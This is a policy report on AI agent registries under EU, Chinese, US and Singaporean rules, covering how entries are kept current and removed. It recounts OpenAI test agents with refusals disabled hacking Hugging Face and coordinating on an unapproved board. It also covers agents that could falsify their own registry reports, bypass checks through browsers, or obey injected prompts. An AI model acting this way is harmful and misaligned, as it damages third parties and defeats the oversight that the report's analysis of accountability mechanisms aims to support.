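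The "agent profile" that Hadfield and colleagues propose would put much of this information together. It would include a "bill of materials", a manufacturing term for a list of a product's parts. This would list the models behind the agent, the tests they had undergone and the agent's provider. The profile would also name the person or organisation the agent acts for, and state what the agent may do and who approved this.

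The chain can break at almost every link, though. It never starts if the agent shows no identifier, and the AI Agent Index suggests that most agents give websites little information that the sites can reliably check. In the EU, the chain also breaks at private deployers because they do not have to register.

Tools would often have no entry to point to, since their makers mostly fall outside the AI Act. If a fault in the web search tool caused the college's crash, nobody could use the register to find the other agents that rely on that tool. Lawmakers could require every toolmaker to register, but this would cover a huge number of ordinary software companies. Listing the tools in each deployment's entry would be more practical, using standard names so officials could search for them.

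The link to the model can also mislead. Some products choose the model automatically for each task, so an agent's entry may list three models when only one wrote a particular rejection letter. A customer that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can retrain it, but the agent's entry would still point to the original developer, which had no part in the changes. Solving both problems requires a log of what the agent used, and the companies that run the agent normally keep those logs themselves.

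The outside scheduling agent is the most difficult link because it belongs to a separate chain, with its own deployer, product and model. Suppose it cancels the interviews of everyone who asked for wheelchair access. Antwerp's log would show that its agent requested appointments, but not why the scheduling agent cancelled them. An investigator would need both logs, and perhaps a third if the scheduling agent had passed the work on. Provided every agent in the chain had a registration number, the agents could exchange numbers before they began, which would at least give the investigator a list of companies to ask.

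### Would a register have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

The discussion so far assumes that someone has to register the agent. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested internally, so the incident is a useful case for checking when registration duties begin.

When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it did not know which model had been used or who was operating it, according to Elcomsoft. OpenAI had been running an internal benchmark with the model's refusals of hacking requests deliberately switched off. Early accounts suggested that one or two agents were responsible. METR, a research institute that tests AI models, later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had exchanged messages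 on a board that OpenAI had not approved.

Most registration duties would not have applied to OpenAI's agents. In the EU, a provider registers a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into service, and a hacking benchmark is not one of the listed uses. China's filings are for services offered to the public. The model registry proposed by McKernon and colleagues would require an entry only before public release. Senator Mark Warner cited the break-in when he introduced the AI AGENT Act, but under his bill providers would register to gain access to shopping and other consumer platforms, and OpenAI's agents did not ask for access.

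Duties that begin during development, such as the EU's notification duty for models with systemic risk, come closer. If OpenAI planned to offer the tested models in the EU, the Commission could have known about them before the break-in, but it would still not have known about the test. California's SB 53 covers internal use, but only by requiring large developers to send summaries of their risk assessments to the state.

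Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a registry in 2023 that would have made it illegal to use an unregistered model. Testing a model is arguably using it, so this registry might have gone further and applied to tests too. But it would also have described models rather than the agents that a company builds from them.

Lawmakers could instead base the duty on what a test involves. For example, a developer might have to notify an authority before running a highly capable model with its safety refusals switched off. Large laboratories run too many tests to register each one separately, but they could register a continuing testing programme as a single entry, with a contact who can stop it.

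Hugging Face still could not have looked up the agents, because software that has escaped from a test is unlikely to provide a registration number. Entries for all 1,200 instances would not have helped much either, since every one would have named OpenAI. A short list of the companies running such tests would probably have been more useful, because on the day Hugging Face announced the break-in, officials could have asked each company to check its logs.

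## Keeping entries current and removing them

Even a short list of companies that run risky tests is useful only while it is correct. If the engineer who can stop a test changes jobs in March and the company doesn't update its entry until June, officials who call in April will reach the wrong person. An entry about an agent can go out of date much faster, because its owner may change the model, tools or instructions several times a month.

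### Updating an entry in the EU database

The Tallinn company must create an entry before it sells its recruiting agent, and Antwerp must add its own before using the agent. Annex VIII, as published by the European Commission, then requires both to keep their entries "up to date". It sets no deadline, so it is unclear whether a company that takes two months to correct an entry has broken the law.

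A provider can mark a system as on the market or in service, no longer on the market or in service, or recalled. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, withdrawing a system only keeps it from reaching new customers, while a recall aims to get it back from existing ones, take it out of service or disable it. If the Tallinn company only withdrew its agent, Antwerp could keep using it to rank applicants.

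The form has no option for a suspension, so an authority that stopped an agent for two weeks to investigate a complaint could not show this in the status field. The same problem affects the few biometric systems that need an outside certificate. The form has fields for the certificate's details and a scanned copy, but none for a suspension, so if a notified body suspended the certificate, the entry could look the same as before.

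Under Article 71, providers and deployers enter the data themselves. The article does not mention officials correcting an entry, which could matter if a provider went bankrupt and nobody was left to change the entry's status.

### When a changed system counts as a new one

The provider must assess a high-risk system again after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change made after the system goes on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

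*Recital 128* of the EU AI Act treats a system as new after a change such as a new operating system or software architecture. Article 49 does not specify whether the provider then opens a second entry or revises the first. A second entry linked to the first would be better for a rejected applicant, who could see which version was in use when the application was rejected.

Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance do not count. Article 43 applies this rule explicitly to systems that keep learning after release, as long as the technical documentation describes the expected changes. The Tallinn company could therefore assess its agent with all three models at the start, and a customer who later switched between them would probably not trigger a new assessment.

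CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment. A broad one takes more work at first but saves work later. A provider might also be tempted to list "any future model" as a planned change, but regulators should not accept this, because the provider cannot have assessed a model that does not exist yet.

CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, works through the case of a retailer that buys a tool to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to pick employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. This is likely to be a substantial modification. CERRE finds it harder to classify three other changes:

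- retraining the model on the last twelve months of applications;
- lowering the score needed for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings page;
- an upgrade in which the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version.

The new shortlist score is the most instructive example for agents because it changes who gets interviews, even though the code and training data stay the same.

*Article 96* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation when CERRE published its paper in June 2026. CERRE wants the guidelines not to count routine updates as substantial modifications. This would benefit its members, but the argument is reasonable, because providers might delay repairs if each one required a new assessment. However, many small updates could add up to a different product.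 CERRE suggests that the Commission could require a periodic check for this, but warns about the cost.

A customer can also change the agent. If Antwerp substantially modified it, the city would become its provider and take on the provider's duties. CERRE finds no direct duty for Antwerp to tell the Tallinn company, so the company's registry entry could still describe the agent as it was before the change.

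None of this applies to agents outside the high-risk class. In its answers to companies, the European Commission says that in principle the evolution of an AI system "does not have legal implications". For example, a shopping agent could gain access to its owner's savings account without anyone having to update a register.

### China's deadlines

Under Article 24 of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, a company must report a change in its filed information within 10 working days. If it stops offering the service, it must cancel the filing within 20 working days (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by DigiChina, 2022).

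The filed information includes the company's name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm and the self-assessment report. On a strict reading, a company would have 10 days to report any change that made the self-assessment wrong. A company that misses the deadline first gets a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, officials can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000), a small amount for a large company.

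Chinese officials can also remove entries themselves. They cancel a filing if the company obtained it with false documents, closed the service without cancelling it, or lost its business licence. These rules handle bankrupt providers better than the EU's do.

The rules are less clear for generative AI. AppInChina advises companies to complete a change procedure when filed information changes and to reassess a model after a material update. Fine-tuning a filed model, merging it with another model, or substantially changing its safety layer will probably require a full filing.

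The national standard gives limited guidance on new versions of a filed model. The final text, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), mentions re-testing after an update as one example of a measure developers may adopt to keep training safe. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 described the filing procedures as "poorly formalized and constantly changing", so a company would do well to ask its provincial office before releasing a major update.

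### Four changes to the recruiting agent

Suppose Antwerp's agent receives a new model version, a tool that searches applicants' social media, permission to send rejections without a recruiter's approval, and an instruction to prefer people who live nearby, all in one week. Each change could affect who gets a job. The table shows what the rules would probably require. Its last column assumes that the partner in Suzhou makes the same changes to its public app.

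| Change | New assessment in the EU? | Change to the provider's EU entry? | Change to the Chinese filing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | If it was unplanned and affects, for example, accuracy | No, since the form has no field for the model | Probably not, if the model belongs to the same filed family |
| Social media search | If it was unplanned and affects compliance | Yes, because the agent uses new data | Perhaps, if it changes the form of the service |
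| Rejections without approval | Probably, if unplanned, because human oversight is a legal requirement | Perhaps, in the description of functions | Probably not |
| Preference for nearby applicants | If it was unplanned and, for example, makes the results more biased | Perhaps, in the description of operating logic | Probably not |

The EU's test is broad enough to cover all four changes, which makes it one of the more useful parts of the Act for agents. A rule based on training compute would cover the new model at most. However, whoever makes a change initially decides whether it is substantial under the EU's test, and even a change that requires months of new testing may alter little in the public entry.

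An agent can also behave differently because somebody changed another system. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and a second uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider makes a planned recalibration that improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The alarms may now be less reliable, although nobody has modified the alarm system. Similarly, an update to the outside scheduling agent could affect Antwerp's applicants even if Antwerp's entry remained entirely accurate.

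### How often an entry would be right

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how much the filing deadline matters. Suppose relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate of r per day, and someone files each one exactly d days later. The entry is accurate at a given moment if no change happened during the previous d days. On average, rd changes happen in a period of that length, and for independent random events the probability of none is:

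P(accurate) = e^(−rd)

If an agent changes at random, r times a day on average, and its provider files each change d days later, its registry entry is accurate a fraction e^(−rd) of the time, where e is about 2.718. For an agent that changes once a week on average, r is 1/7. If its provider files each change after 14 days, rd is 2 and the entry is accurate about 14% of the time. If the provider files after one day, this rises to about 87%.

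| Average rate of change | Filed after 14 days | Filed after 1 day | Filed after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once every 90 days | 86% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Once a week | 14% | 87% | 99% |
| Once a day | Almost never | 37% | 96% |

China's deadline of 10 working days for updates is normally 14 calendar days. That works fairly well for a product that changes every three months, but an agent that changed every week would have an outdated entry most of the time, even if its provider met every deadline.

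The model doesn't account for the fact that real changes often come in batches. If a company released four changes together every 28 days and filed them 14 days later, it would still average one change a week, but its entry would be accurate 50% of the time instead of 14%. The model also counts all errors equally, although an outdated product name matters much less than an outdated spending limit.

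More importantly, it assumes that someone files every change correctly. If nobody files a change, the entry stays wrong until somebody notices, however short the deadline is. Antwerp may not even know that the Tallinn company has updated the software.

A registry can also improve accuracy by requiring facts that change less often. Antwerp could register limits on what its agent may do, such as using only seven named tools and never rejecting an applicant without approval. It could then switch those tools on and off without filing an update. This resembles the EU's exception for planned changes and has the same weakness, since an entry can stay accurate by permitting nearly everything, which leaves readers with almost no information about the agent.

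### Automatic updates

The other way to raise accuracy is to shorten the delay. The Tallinn company's software could report every change in a customer's model or tools to the registry within seconds. If each of its 200 customers made one change a week, the registry would receive about 10,400 updates a year from this one product. Officials could not read them all, but software could flag important changes, such as new access to a bank account.

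The EU database would need some additions to let providers' software update entries. The European Commission's text of Article 71 says that public entries should be machine-readable, which helps buyers' software look them up, but it does not mention a way for software to submit changes. Providers are currently expected to fill in an online form.

Periodic filing and automatic updating can be falsified in different ways. The person who fills in a periodic form can lie, guess or copy last year's answers. An owner could also give an agent forbidden permissions between filings and remove them before the next form is due. However, the person who fills in the form also signs a statement, so a prosecutor has someone to question.

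Automatic updates make that trick harder, but they depend on whoever controls the reporting software. The provider could program it to leave out an embarrassing tool. An intruder who stole the provider's digital key could send false updates in its name, because a digital signature proves only which key signed a message, not that the message is true. A customer who runs the agent on its own computers could block the reports. The agent might also interfere with the reports if it had permission to edit its own settings, as MJ Rathbun had for its instruction file.

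The registry should compare a provider's reports with records the provider does not control. The model's supplier knows which version it has billed for, and a bank knows the spending limit on an account. These records can't confirm everything in a report, and a downloaded model produces no bills, but a provider would need help from others to falsify the facts they do cover.

A person still has to provide or check some of the information. Software can record that Antwerp changed its instructions on Tuesday, but an official or auditor has to judge whether the new wording disadvantages anyone. The registry should probably update the listed models, tools and permissions automatically and have a named person confirm the purpose and contact details once or twice a year. An entry could expire if nobody confirmed them, which would also remove abandoned agents from the registry.

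### What removal does to a running agent

Deleting an agent's entry does not stop the agent, because it runs on computers outside the registry and still has its model, passwords and instructions. The wholesaler's purchasing agent, for example, could place its next order a minute after the registry deleted its entry.

To stop the agent, someone has to shut down the software, cut off its access to the model or cancel its passwords and payment details. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a Chinese standards committee issued security guidelines in July 2026 that call for organisations to wipe a retired agent's data completely and revoke its credentials. The guidelines also recommend an internal register of agents and monitoring for unapproved ones, so that a company can find an agent it thought it had switched off.

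A registry cannot do any of this to a wholesaler that refuses to cooperate. The registry's decision has an effect only if the shops, banks and websites the agent uses check the register and turn the agent away. The same is true when a regulator deregisters a provider, as the AI AGENT Act would allow.

Services also have to check an agent's registration at the moment of access. Suppose the wholesaler's agent places 20 orders an hour, and its suppliers download the list of valid registrations once a day. If the registry suspends the agent at a random time, the suppliers will keep accepting its orders for 12 hours on average, or about 240 orders. A supplier that looked up the agent before every order would refuse the first order after the suspension, while one that checked only when the wholesaler opened its account would keep accepting orders indefinitely.

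Most existing access conditions involve a single early check. Antwerp has to find the recruiting agent in the EU database before first using it, and a Chinese app store may ask for a filing number when a developer submits an app. China's algorithm rules come a little closer to a continuing check, because a company must display its filing number and link it to the published filing. A user could follow the link at any time, though few are likely to do so before using the service.

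Checking every time has drawbacks. If the registry's computers failed, shops would have to either refuse every agent or admit them all. The registry would also have a record of where Maria's agent went and when, which her separate codes for each website are meant to prevent.

A registry could reduce both problems by giving each agent a digital pass that expires after an hour. A shop could verify the pass without contacting the registry, and officials could suspend an agent by refusing to renew its pass. The agent could then keep operating for at most an hour, and a short registry outage would not stop all trade. A bank might still want a live check before a large payment, since an hour is long enough to empty an account.

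When an agent is permanently retired, the registry should keep its entry and mark it as closed. People often complain months later, and the college whose website crashed would need to know who was running the agent that day. The EU already requires providers to keep the declaration of conformity for 10 years after a system goes on the market or into service. A shorter period would be fairer for a private owner such as Maria, because a record of her agents could remain sensitive long after she stops using them.

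## The first agent registries and what they borrow

Officials in three countries have begun to design registries for AI agents. A bill in the US Senate would require agents to be registered before entering large online platforms. Chinese ministries are considering a directory in which agents could find one another. Singapore's registry is for government employees' agents.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is mainly a competition bill. Suppose a shopper wants an independent agent to buy her groceries on Amazon, but Amazon would rather she used its own assistant, Alexa. The bill would require any platform with more than 50 million monthly American customers or subscribers to let her agent do whatever she could do there herself. Warner's office (2026) points to an earlier version of the idea in his ACCESS Act, first introduced in 2019, which would have let people choose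 an outside service to manage their social media settings.

Unrestricted access would also let in fraudsters, so the bill limits the right of access to agents in a registry at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, gives the example of "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app that collected Facebook users' data for Cambridge Analytica. The example is awkward because a dishonest developer can also register.

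Warner published a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The U.S. Senate's official record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The introduced version probably differs little from the draft, because it also has 25 pages, cites the same federal laws, and has the same main parts, as described by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The firm lists the bill as pending in committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

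The details below come from the U.S. Senate's June draft of the *AI AGENT Act*.

### What a provider would have to do

Under the draft, the Ohio shopper's grocery agent would be a "custodial user agent", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform, within set limits and with a way to revoke the permission. If a start-up sold her the agent, the start-up, as provider, would have to register with the FTC before any of its agents used a platform's interface.

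Warner's office promises a registry of agents, but the draft requires providers to register, not individual agents. One registration could therefore cover separate agents for groceries, travel and managing bank accounts. The draft also doesn't list what a registration must contain, whereas the EU's form for high-risk systems has 13 points. The FTC could fill this gap by requiring useful details, such as which accounts each agent can use, or it could require only a name and a signature.

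The FTC may let providers register by self-attestation, in which the start-up itself states that it meets the requirements. The FTC or an approved certification body must then evaluate the registration within 180 days. The draft does not require the start-up to wait for the result, so its agents could apparently begin shopping at once. Warner's office, however, refers to "pre-vetting", and CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* also describes the list as vetted. A list that includes providers nobody has evaluated yet is not really vetted, and the FTC would need to mark which ones were still waiting.

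An agent that changed every week would also have changed about 26 times by the 180th day. The draft does not require registrations to be updated, and it is unclear whether the evaluator should assess the agent the start-up first described or the version now buying groceries.

Private individuals might have to register as well, because the draft counts any user who operates an agent on their own behalf as a provider. If Maria lived in America and ran an open-source shopping agent on her own laptop, she would have to register before it used a large platform's interface. Her agent would owe her a duty of loyalty that she could not waive, even though she was the one running it. EU law, by contrast, leaves out people who use AI only in their private lives. If a million Americans registered such agents at about the same time, the FTC and the certifiers would have to evaluate more than 5,500 registrations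 a day to meet the deadline. A short declaration would make more sense for people who run an agent only for themselves.

### Certification bodies

The FTC could recognise independent bodies that publish standards for agents and periodically assess whether providers meet them. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified provider would have a "rebuttable presumption" of compliance. In a dispute, the FTC would assume that the provider had met its duties and would need evidence to show otherwise.

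The draft forbids the FTC to recognise a certifier that any single provider or platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one of them. This is a weak test of independence. A certifier that earned a third of its income from each of three large AI companies would pass, even though losing any one of them could ruin it. Certifiers also compete for business, and a provider would prefer one that asked fewer questions. The FTC could reduce this problem by repeating some assessments itself.

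### Losing access

The FTC would have to write rules for deregistering a provider that breached its duties or offered an agent that did. The draft is unclear about how many violations this takes. One passage seems to allow deregistration after a single violation, while another attributes an agent's violations to its provider only when there is "a pattern or practice" of them. The summary from Warner's office is no clearer, since it mentions violations in one place and repeat violations in another.

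Under the draft, a large platform may refuse an agent if its provider has not registered, if it repeatedly helps with fraud, or if its user has withdrawn permission. The draft does not require the platform to refuse any agent, so a platform that earned money from an unregistered agent's purchases could let it stay, and the FTC would have to pursue the agent's provider instead. Amazon has a strong commercial reason to turn away agents that compete with Alexa, so a right to refuse them may be enough in its case.

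The greater danger is that platforms refuse too many agents. The draft requires platforms to set privacy and security standards for agents, to the extent reasonably necessary to address a threat to the platform or to users' data. They would have to file these standards with the FTC, which would publish them. If Amazon refused the start-up's agent on security grounds, it would have to report its reasons to both the start-up and the FTC. The start-up would then have provisionally 14 days to fix the problem, and could appeal to the FTC. The FTC would publish Amazon's report after removing personal and commercially sensitive information.

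These reports could be one of the most useful parts of the scheme. Nobody knows how many AI apps Chinese stores have refused for lack of a filing number. Under the American draft, researchers could at least count the refusals platforms made for security reasons and read why.

Smaller shops would have no duties towards agents and could admit or refuse any of them. An agent can also avoid the interface by taking over a user's browser and acting as if it were the user. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not deal with such software. Some agents already work this way, and their traffic can look much like a person's. The registry would be much less effective if providers could bypass it like this.

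### Passing work to another agent

Under the draft, the grocery agent may ask another company's agent to look for discount coupons only if the shopper has given express and specific permission, which she can withdraw. The coupon agent would then owe her the same duties as the grocery agent does.

Earlier AI registers have nothing like this rule. The EU's form has no field for other companies' agents, so the Tallinn company's recruiting agent could hand work to an outside scheduling agent, and its entry wouldn't show it. An American user would at least have approved the second agent, and could withdraw her permission if it did something wrong.

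The rule applies only to agents that another entity operates, so the start-up could divide the shopper's order among a thousand copies of its own agent without asking her. The draft also does not require the coupon agent's provider to register unless that agent uses a large platform's interface, so an investigator could find the first company in the chain on the register but not the second.

Agents would also have to record their actions in real time and show the records to the user on request. These records are less helpful to anyone the user has harmed, because the user may tell the agent to delete them. If the shopper had used her agent to post fake reviews, she could delete the evidence from the agent's log, although the platform would still have its own records.

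The draft would require the FTC to set up a complaints procedure, but only users, large platforms and, oddly, the agents themselves could use it. The summary from Warner's office lists the agents' providers instead of the agents, which is presumably what the drafters meant. Anyone else would need another way to complain.

### Older ideas in the American bill

| Part of the bill | Closest older arrangement | What is new |
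|---|---|---|
| Providers register | New York's coming register of large AI developers | Registration brings a right of access to platforms |
| Self-attestation | The EU declaration of conformity | An evaluation must follow within 180 days |
| Certification bodies | The outside assessors that EU law requires for a few biometric systems | The certificate is optional and helps the provider in a dispute |
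| Deregistration | The 2023 proposal for a registry of large models | The sanction falls on a provider and so on all its agents |
| Platforms may refuse the unregistered | Chinese app stores that ask for filing numbers | Platforms must justify refusals on security grounds |
| Limits on passing authority | None in the earlier AI registers | The user must approve each outside agent |

The right of access may matter most, because it gives companies a reason to register. A European company that registers a recruitment tool gets permission to sell something it could have sold freely before the law, but an American start-up that registered would get into shops that might otherwise have shut it out. It would probably register even if it thought the FTC was unlikely to catch it. An agent like MJ Rathbun would not have this incentive, because its operator already had the access they wanted.

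### Criticisms of the bill

The draft assumes that someone can check whether an agent has been loyal. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, doubts that this is possible yet. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), she argues that nobody can reliably explain why an agent did something, and that when several agents work together, it may be impossible to tell which one caused the harm.

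If the grocery agent buys a more expensive coffee than usual, it may have guessed that the shopper would enjoy it, or the start-up may have programmed it to favour a brand that pays a commission. The purchase would look the same in the log either way. Goodman warns that it may be hard to tell whether an agent has made an honest mistake about what a customer wants or is serving its provider. An evaluator would have to run the agent through many similar purchases and see whether it kept favouring the brand that pays the commission.

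Goodman does not think this is fatal, because a law can push engineers to develop methods that do not exist yet if the institutions behind it are strong enough. The draft gives the standards agency NIST 180 days to identify or develop technical standards, including ways to check an agent's identity and registration status and to pass on a user's withdrawal of permission in real time. The Act would take effect within a year of becoming law. This timetable seems optimistic for standards covering messaging, shopping, personal finance and social media, especially since the registry would depend on some of them from its first day.

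This part of Goodman's criticism applies more strongly to the duty of loyalty than to the registry. The FTC can record who provides an agent, or show that its provider is no longer registered, without understanding the agent's reasoning, but fairly deregistering a provider for disloyalty is much harder.

Goodman's other objection is that the registration requirement may assume a more independent FTC than now exists. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the heads of independent agencies, including the FTC's commissioners. A president could, for example, press the commission to deregister a company that had criticised the government. The draft provides an appeal when a platform refuses an agent, but not when the FTC deregisters a provider, which would probably have to go to court. Lawmakers could add an appeal for providers without much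 difficulty.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle whether the user, hotel, platform or provider should bear the loss if a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than expected. The bill leaves a working group of federal agencies to address harms to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse and honest mistakes. The firm also worries about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions on a web page and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. A registered agent is as vulnerable to this as an unregistered one, and large platforms would have to admit more agents.

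The FTC may not need the bill to punish companies for what their agents do. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC*, an October 2026 opinion piece, that liability under consumer protection law already extends to the actions of autonomous agents. If so, the registry would mainly help the FTC find the provider and give platforms grounds to refuse its agents. The bill would also increase the penalties by requiring the FTC to treat each affected user as a separate violation, so a fault that affected 10,000 shoppers would count as 10,000 violations.

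Senator Mark Warner has also proposed a public registry of frontier models already on the market. His Secure AI Development Act would create it and require tests led by the National Security Agency before frontier models are released, according to *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), a booklet from his office. The booklet does not mention any link between this registry and the one for agents, so the FTC might have no quick way to find the agents that ran on a faulty model.

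### China's directory for agents

On 8 May 2026 three Chinese government bodies, including the national internet regulator, published a policy called the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, includes an English translation. Point 4, on registration, has little in common with point 11, on filing.

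Under point 4, officials are to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms". The platforms would manage agents' digital identities, help people or software find agents, and hold declarations of what each agent can do. They would also let users look up an agent's developer, deployment, interface protocols and compliance certificates.

Suppose a factory in Wuhan uses an agent to arrange deliveries. The agent could search the platform for a haulage firm's agent, read that it accepts loads of up to ten tonnes, and find out which protocol to use for booking. Before paying, it could check who developed the other agent and whether an outside body had certified it.

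This is closer to a business directory than to the existing algorithm and generative AI filings. The regulator publishes those filings mainly to show which services it has accepted, and a haulage firm gains little from being listed there. A directory entry could bring the firm customers, so it would have a reason to register even without a fine. It would also have a reason to correct its entry when its protocol changed, because otherwise no bookings would arrive.

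The same incentive could make companies less honest in their entries. A European provider may be tempted to understate what its product can do, since a more ambitious description could put it in the high-risk class. The haulage firm is tempted instead to claim that its agent can handle every kind of load. The Opinions encourage outside testing and voluntary credit ratings for companies in the agent business, with sanctions for false advertising and hidden defects. Ratings could discourage exaggeration if the platform displayed them, but they would not help with agents whose owners want to keep them hidden.

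The Opinions do not specify whether a digital identity would belong to the haulage firm's whole product, each branch's deployment or each running copy. Point 4 also gives no rules for updating or removing an entry, and does not state whether the public could search everything. A directory that agents use to find partners would have to be open to many readers, so it would be a poor place to keep the names of private owners.

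### Filing for sensitive sectors

Point 11 is much closer to existing practice. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the internet regulator and the authority for each sector would decide where companies may use agents, and could require filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the government would rely on companies' own assessments, reports to the authorities, and rules set by platforms and industry bodies.

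The procedures are familiar, but the criteria for requiring a filing are new for China. Its earlier filings depend on whether a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Opinions sort agents by where companies use them and their possible effects, which is closer to the EU's approach. An agent that approved loans inside a bank would probably not need the generative AI filing, because the public never uses it, but it could need a filing under point 11.

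The text does not list the sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs expects stricter treatment around finance, health care, government services, the courts, transport, energy and public security. Recruitment is not on that list, although it is one of the clearest high-risk uses in the EU. Sorting agents by sector also takes little account of their powers, so an ordinary office agent with access to the company's bank account might face only a self-assessment.

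Point 6 of the Opinions would make a better test for such cases. It calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may take, those that need the user's permission, and those the agent may take by itself. A shopping agent might compare prices freely, ask before paying, and never be able to close its owner's bank account. The Opinions do not connect this division to registration, but a registry could use it as a form, with a list of actions under each heading. Shops and officials would learn more from these lists than from a general description of the agent's purpose.

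The wording of the Opinions suggests that they are not enforceable, although some commentators describe them as enforceable since July 2026. "Explore" and "study" are instructions to officials, and the passages on registration and filing contain no deadline, form or penalty for companies. Point 11 says that authorities will act in accordance with laws, regulations and standards, so the legal force of a filing would have to come from those. Until a more specific rule applies, the Wuhan factory cannot tell from the Opinions when it must file or what it must submit. The 2026 report that described Chinese guidance as calling for a central lookup platform was right about the direction, but the Opinions are more tentative and do not settle whether there will be one platform or several.

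The filing plan may still become binding quickly, since China began generative AI filing under a fairly vague legal provision and worked out the details in practice. The directory is harder to predict because it depends on companies adopting technical standards for identity and communication.

According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts expect to control agents by limiting their computing power, credit and access, and by switching systems off when necessary. These limits would do more than a registry to stop the factory's agent from overspending. For example, a bank could cap the agent's account at 50,000 yuan without checking whether its registration is up to date.

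### An employer's registry in Singapore

The Singapore government's registry of agents is for about 150,000 public officers. Registering agents for this large workforce is a much smaller problem than registering every agent in Singapore, because the government is the officers' employer.

Suppose an officer in a housing department builds an agent that drafts replies to tenants. The agent needs an account to read their emails, and the department controls the accounts. The department could refuse to issue one until the officer has registered the agent, named a person responsible for it and listed what it may do. The officer would not have to remember a separate legal duty to register, because the agent could not read the emails until it was registered.

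An employer has other ways to find an agent that someone has left off the list. Its network records show which outside services its staff's computers contact, and its bills show which AI products it pays for. It can ask staff directly and discipline those who give false answers. When an officer leaves, the personnel department can look up which agents no longer have an owner. A state that wanted to register private agents would have none of these means of finding one that a hobbyist runs on a spare computer. It doesn't know who runs agents, cannot routinely inspect home networks, and may have no authority over an operator abroad.

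Removal is easier too. If the housing agent began sending tenants the wrong rent figures, the department could cancel its account within minutes, without having to persuade thousands of shops and websites to consult a register.

An employer's list can still be incomplete. American federal agencies and California's prison service both left known systems out of official inventories, which relied on offices to answer a questionnaire, often long after the software was in use. Registration works better when it is part of getting an account. Even then, an officer could paste a tenant's letter into an agent on a personal phone, and the department would have no record of it.

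The volume of changes could also be a problem. If one officer in ten had a single agent, the registry would hold 15,000 entries. If each agent changed once a month, staff would have to process 180,000 changes a year, or about 490 a day. The government would need software to record most of them, and could reserve human review for changes such as new permission to send money.

Private companies can keep smaller registries of their own. After the Hugging Face break-in, Davis Wright Tremaine advised company lawyers to draw up an inventory of agents, their credentials and their network access, and to give each agent only the powers it needs.

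An employer's registry does little for outsiders unless the employer makes part of it public. A tenant who received a strange email could not use a private registry to check whether it came from the housing department's agent or a fraudster. The government could solve this with a public page that confirmed only an agent's number and department. The page would still not help officials check the agents that tenants send to them, because those agents belong to someone else.

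### The three designs beside the older registers

For Singapore, the table shows what a government can require as an employer, which may differ from the rules of the actual registry.

| | US: AI AGENT Act, June draft | China: Opinions on agents | Singapore: an employer's registry | EU: high-risk database | China: existing filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Provider | Agent, not further defined | Agent that staff use at work | System, plus each public body's use of it | Algorithm, generative service or application |
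| Trigger | Use of a large platform's interface | Not settled for the directory; sensitive sector for filing | Request for an account | Listed sensitive use | Power to influence or mobilise the public |
| Contents | For the FTC to decide | Identity, capabilities, developer, deployment, protocols, certificates | Responsible person, accounts, permissions | 13 points, including purpose, data and instructions | Short public summary; detailed documents for officials |
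| Checking | Self-attestation allowed; evaluation within 180 days | Testing in sensitive sectors; self-assessment elsewhere | Employer's own staff, before the agent starts | Mostly the provider itself | Officials review public chatbots before launch |
| Readers | Not specified, though platforms must be able to check status | Not specified, but probably broad | Employer, and the public if it chooses | Public, apart from the closed sections | Public for the summary; officials for the rest |
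| Removal | FTC deregisters the provider; platforms may then refuse its agents | No rule for the directory; recalls in sensitive sectors | Employer cancels the agent's accounts | Provider changes the status to withdrawn or recalled | Company or officials cancel an algorithm filing |
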